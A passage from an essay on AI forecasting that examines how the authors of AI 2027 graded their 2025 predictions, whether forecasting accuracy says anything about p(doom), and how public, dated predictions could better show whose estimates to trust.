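*AI 2027* offers such a test. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If something took twelve months instead of the scenario's six, the pace would be 50%. They put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

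The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and the result depended on how it averaged them. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 gave a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category, which gave 58–66%, because it thought computing power was a weaker indicator of how capable AI was becoming.

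The choice of method changes the projected date by 11 months. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 36, moving the date to April 2028, and at 84% they become 25, moving it to May 2027. The authors chose the less flattering method and also published the other results.

They also had to decide how to treat their own mistakes. METR's measure of task length was moving at 104% of the pace in their original model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The boost AI gives to software research scored only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one author said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the boost had been, not because growth had been slow since.

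*AI 2027* presents a single story without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Some of its claims are even harder to grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The scenario's track record therefore provides the least evidence about the claims that matter most for p(doom).

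In August 2026 the team raised its estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Progress may have sped up, but the team had also changed which predictions it graded. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been much too high, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It admitted that a section on China concentrating its AI projects seemed wrong. Its largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, as respondents to the 2025 survey had also done.

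In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's estimate for one company and did not regrade every prediction. But AI's contribution to research had been among the scenario's worst results in February, so someone who had stopped trusting Kokotajlo because of that score would have had reason to reconsider in November.

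Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers systematically compare influential models' predictions with what happens. For *AI 2027*, outsiders could choose the averaging method and decide how to treat errors before seeing the scores.

### Does accuracy carry over to doom?

The 2022 tournament is the best available test of whether forecasters' short-term accuracy is related to their p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of any long-term risk.

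Forecasting skill may not carry over to estimates of AI risk. Or the test may have been too weak to detect a connection, since the groups were similarly accurate and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Either way, nobody can yet use these scores to choose between a p(doom) of 1% and one of 25%.

The argument from fast progress to doom also has a gap. The cautious groups underestimated what AI could do by 2025, which is some reason to expect AGI sooner than they expected. Someone could accept this and still think people will keep control of AGI. If less time to prepare makes disaster more likely, p(doom) should rise somewhat, but the forecasting record doesn't show by how much.

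### Can a good record be borrowed?

A good forecasting score doesn't show that someone reasoned independently. If Ana gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, her Brier score is 0.04. If Bram copies her estimate, he gets the same score. A leaderboard would list them as two good forecasters, and a reader who trusted both would be counting Ana's estimate twice.

Borrowing a belief doesn't make it less accurate. Someone who took a short timeline from Kokotajlo in 2021 may have done better than someone who worked hard and independently arrived at an estimate of 2060. The borrower's success is evidence that they chose a good source, but it adds nothing to the evidence from Kokotajlo's own record.

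It can be better to borrow part of a forecast than all of it. Cotra's 2020 report has a mixed record, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a commenter quoted under the grading of *AI 2027*. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she expected training methods to become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. At her rate, a tenfold improvement would take almost nine years instead of about two. She based the 30% mainly on one paper about progress on an easy image-recognition task.

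Kokotajlo had mostly deferred to Cotra on spending and the price of computing, the two estimates that held up. People who adopted her median of 2050 also adopted her error about efficiency, and no matter how many of them there were, their date depended partly on that one paper. She had said she was least sure of her efficiency estimate, but people who heard only "2050" wouldn't have known that.

### What would a better record look like?

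To help show whose estimates to trust, a prediction needs to be public and dated, with a test that both sides accept beforehand. *My AI Predictions for 2027* exists because its writer thought *AI 2027* was badly wrong and realised that gloating about it later wouldn't count without a public prediction. Two of its predictions for the end of 2027 are that nothing particularly scary will have happened and that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. People could already argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face was particularly scary, and whether the speed-up in AI research that METR estimates counts as meaningful self-improvement.

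Questions on which people disagree are the most informative. If Ana gives a milestone an 80% chance and Emil gives it 20%, its arrival multiplies the odds in favour of Ana's judgement by four. If they had said 60% and 50%, its arrival would multiply those odds by only 1.2.

For one question in the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The question therefore defers to one famous person's judgment to settle a dispute about AGI. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of nine. Both groups expect that he won't, which would shift the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09, so we will probably learn very little from the question.

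In 2023, the institute's worried and sceptical participants found that even a good question may not bring people much closer on doom. The institute and METR later tried another approach in a pilot (METR, 2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how far AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI reached various hypothetical results in AI research. If one of those results occurs, there will be a record of who expected what to follow.

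Forecasters could also record their independent impression and their all-things-considered view separately, and have both scored. In the simple model behind Kokotajlo's August forecast, for example, AI made programmers twice as fast, and an Automated Coder would need to make them 20 times as fast. The speedup beyond normal speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys suggested 3.5 months per doubling, which would give November 2027. Partly out of deference, he chose five months, which gives May 2028. Because the forecast includes both figures, later measurements can show whether deferring made him more accurate.

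If a platform awards prizes for independent impressions, however, Bram has a reason to enter Ana's estimate as his own. The platform could make this harder by collecting first answers before anyone sees the others, or it could reward people for improving the group's forecast. Suppose four people average 60% and Emil's 90% raises the average to 66%. If the event happens, he has improved the group's Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.12. If it doesn't, he has made the score worse. Someone who repeats the 60% earns no reward because the average stays the same. Bram could still earn a reward by copying a good forecaster from outside the group, but that would give the group information it didn't have.
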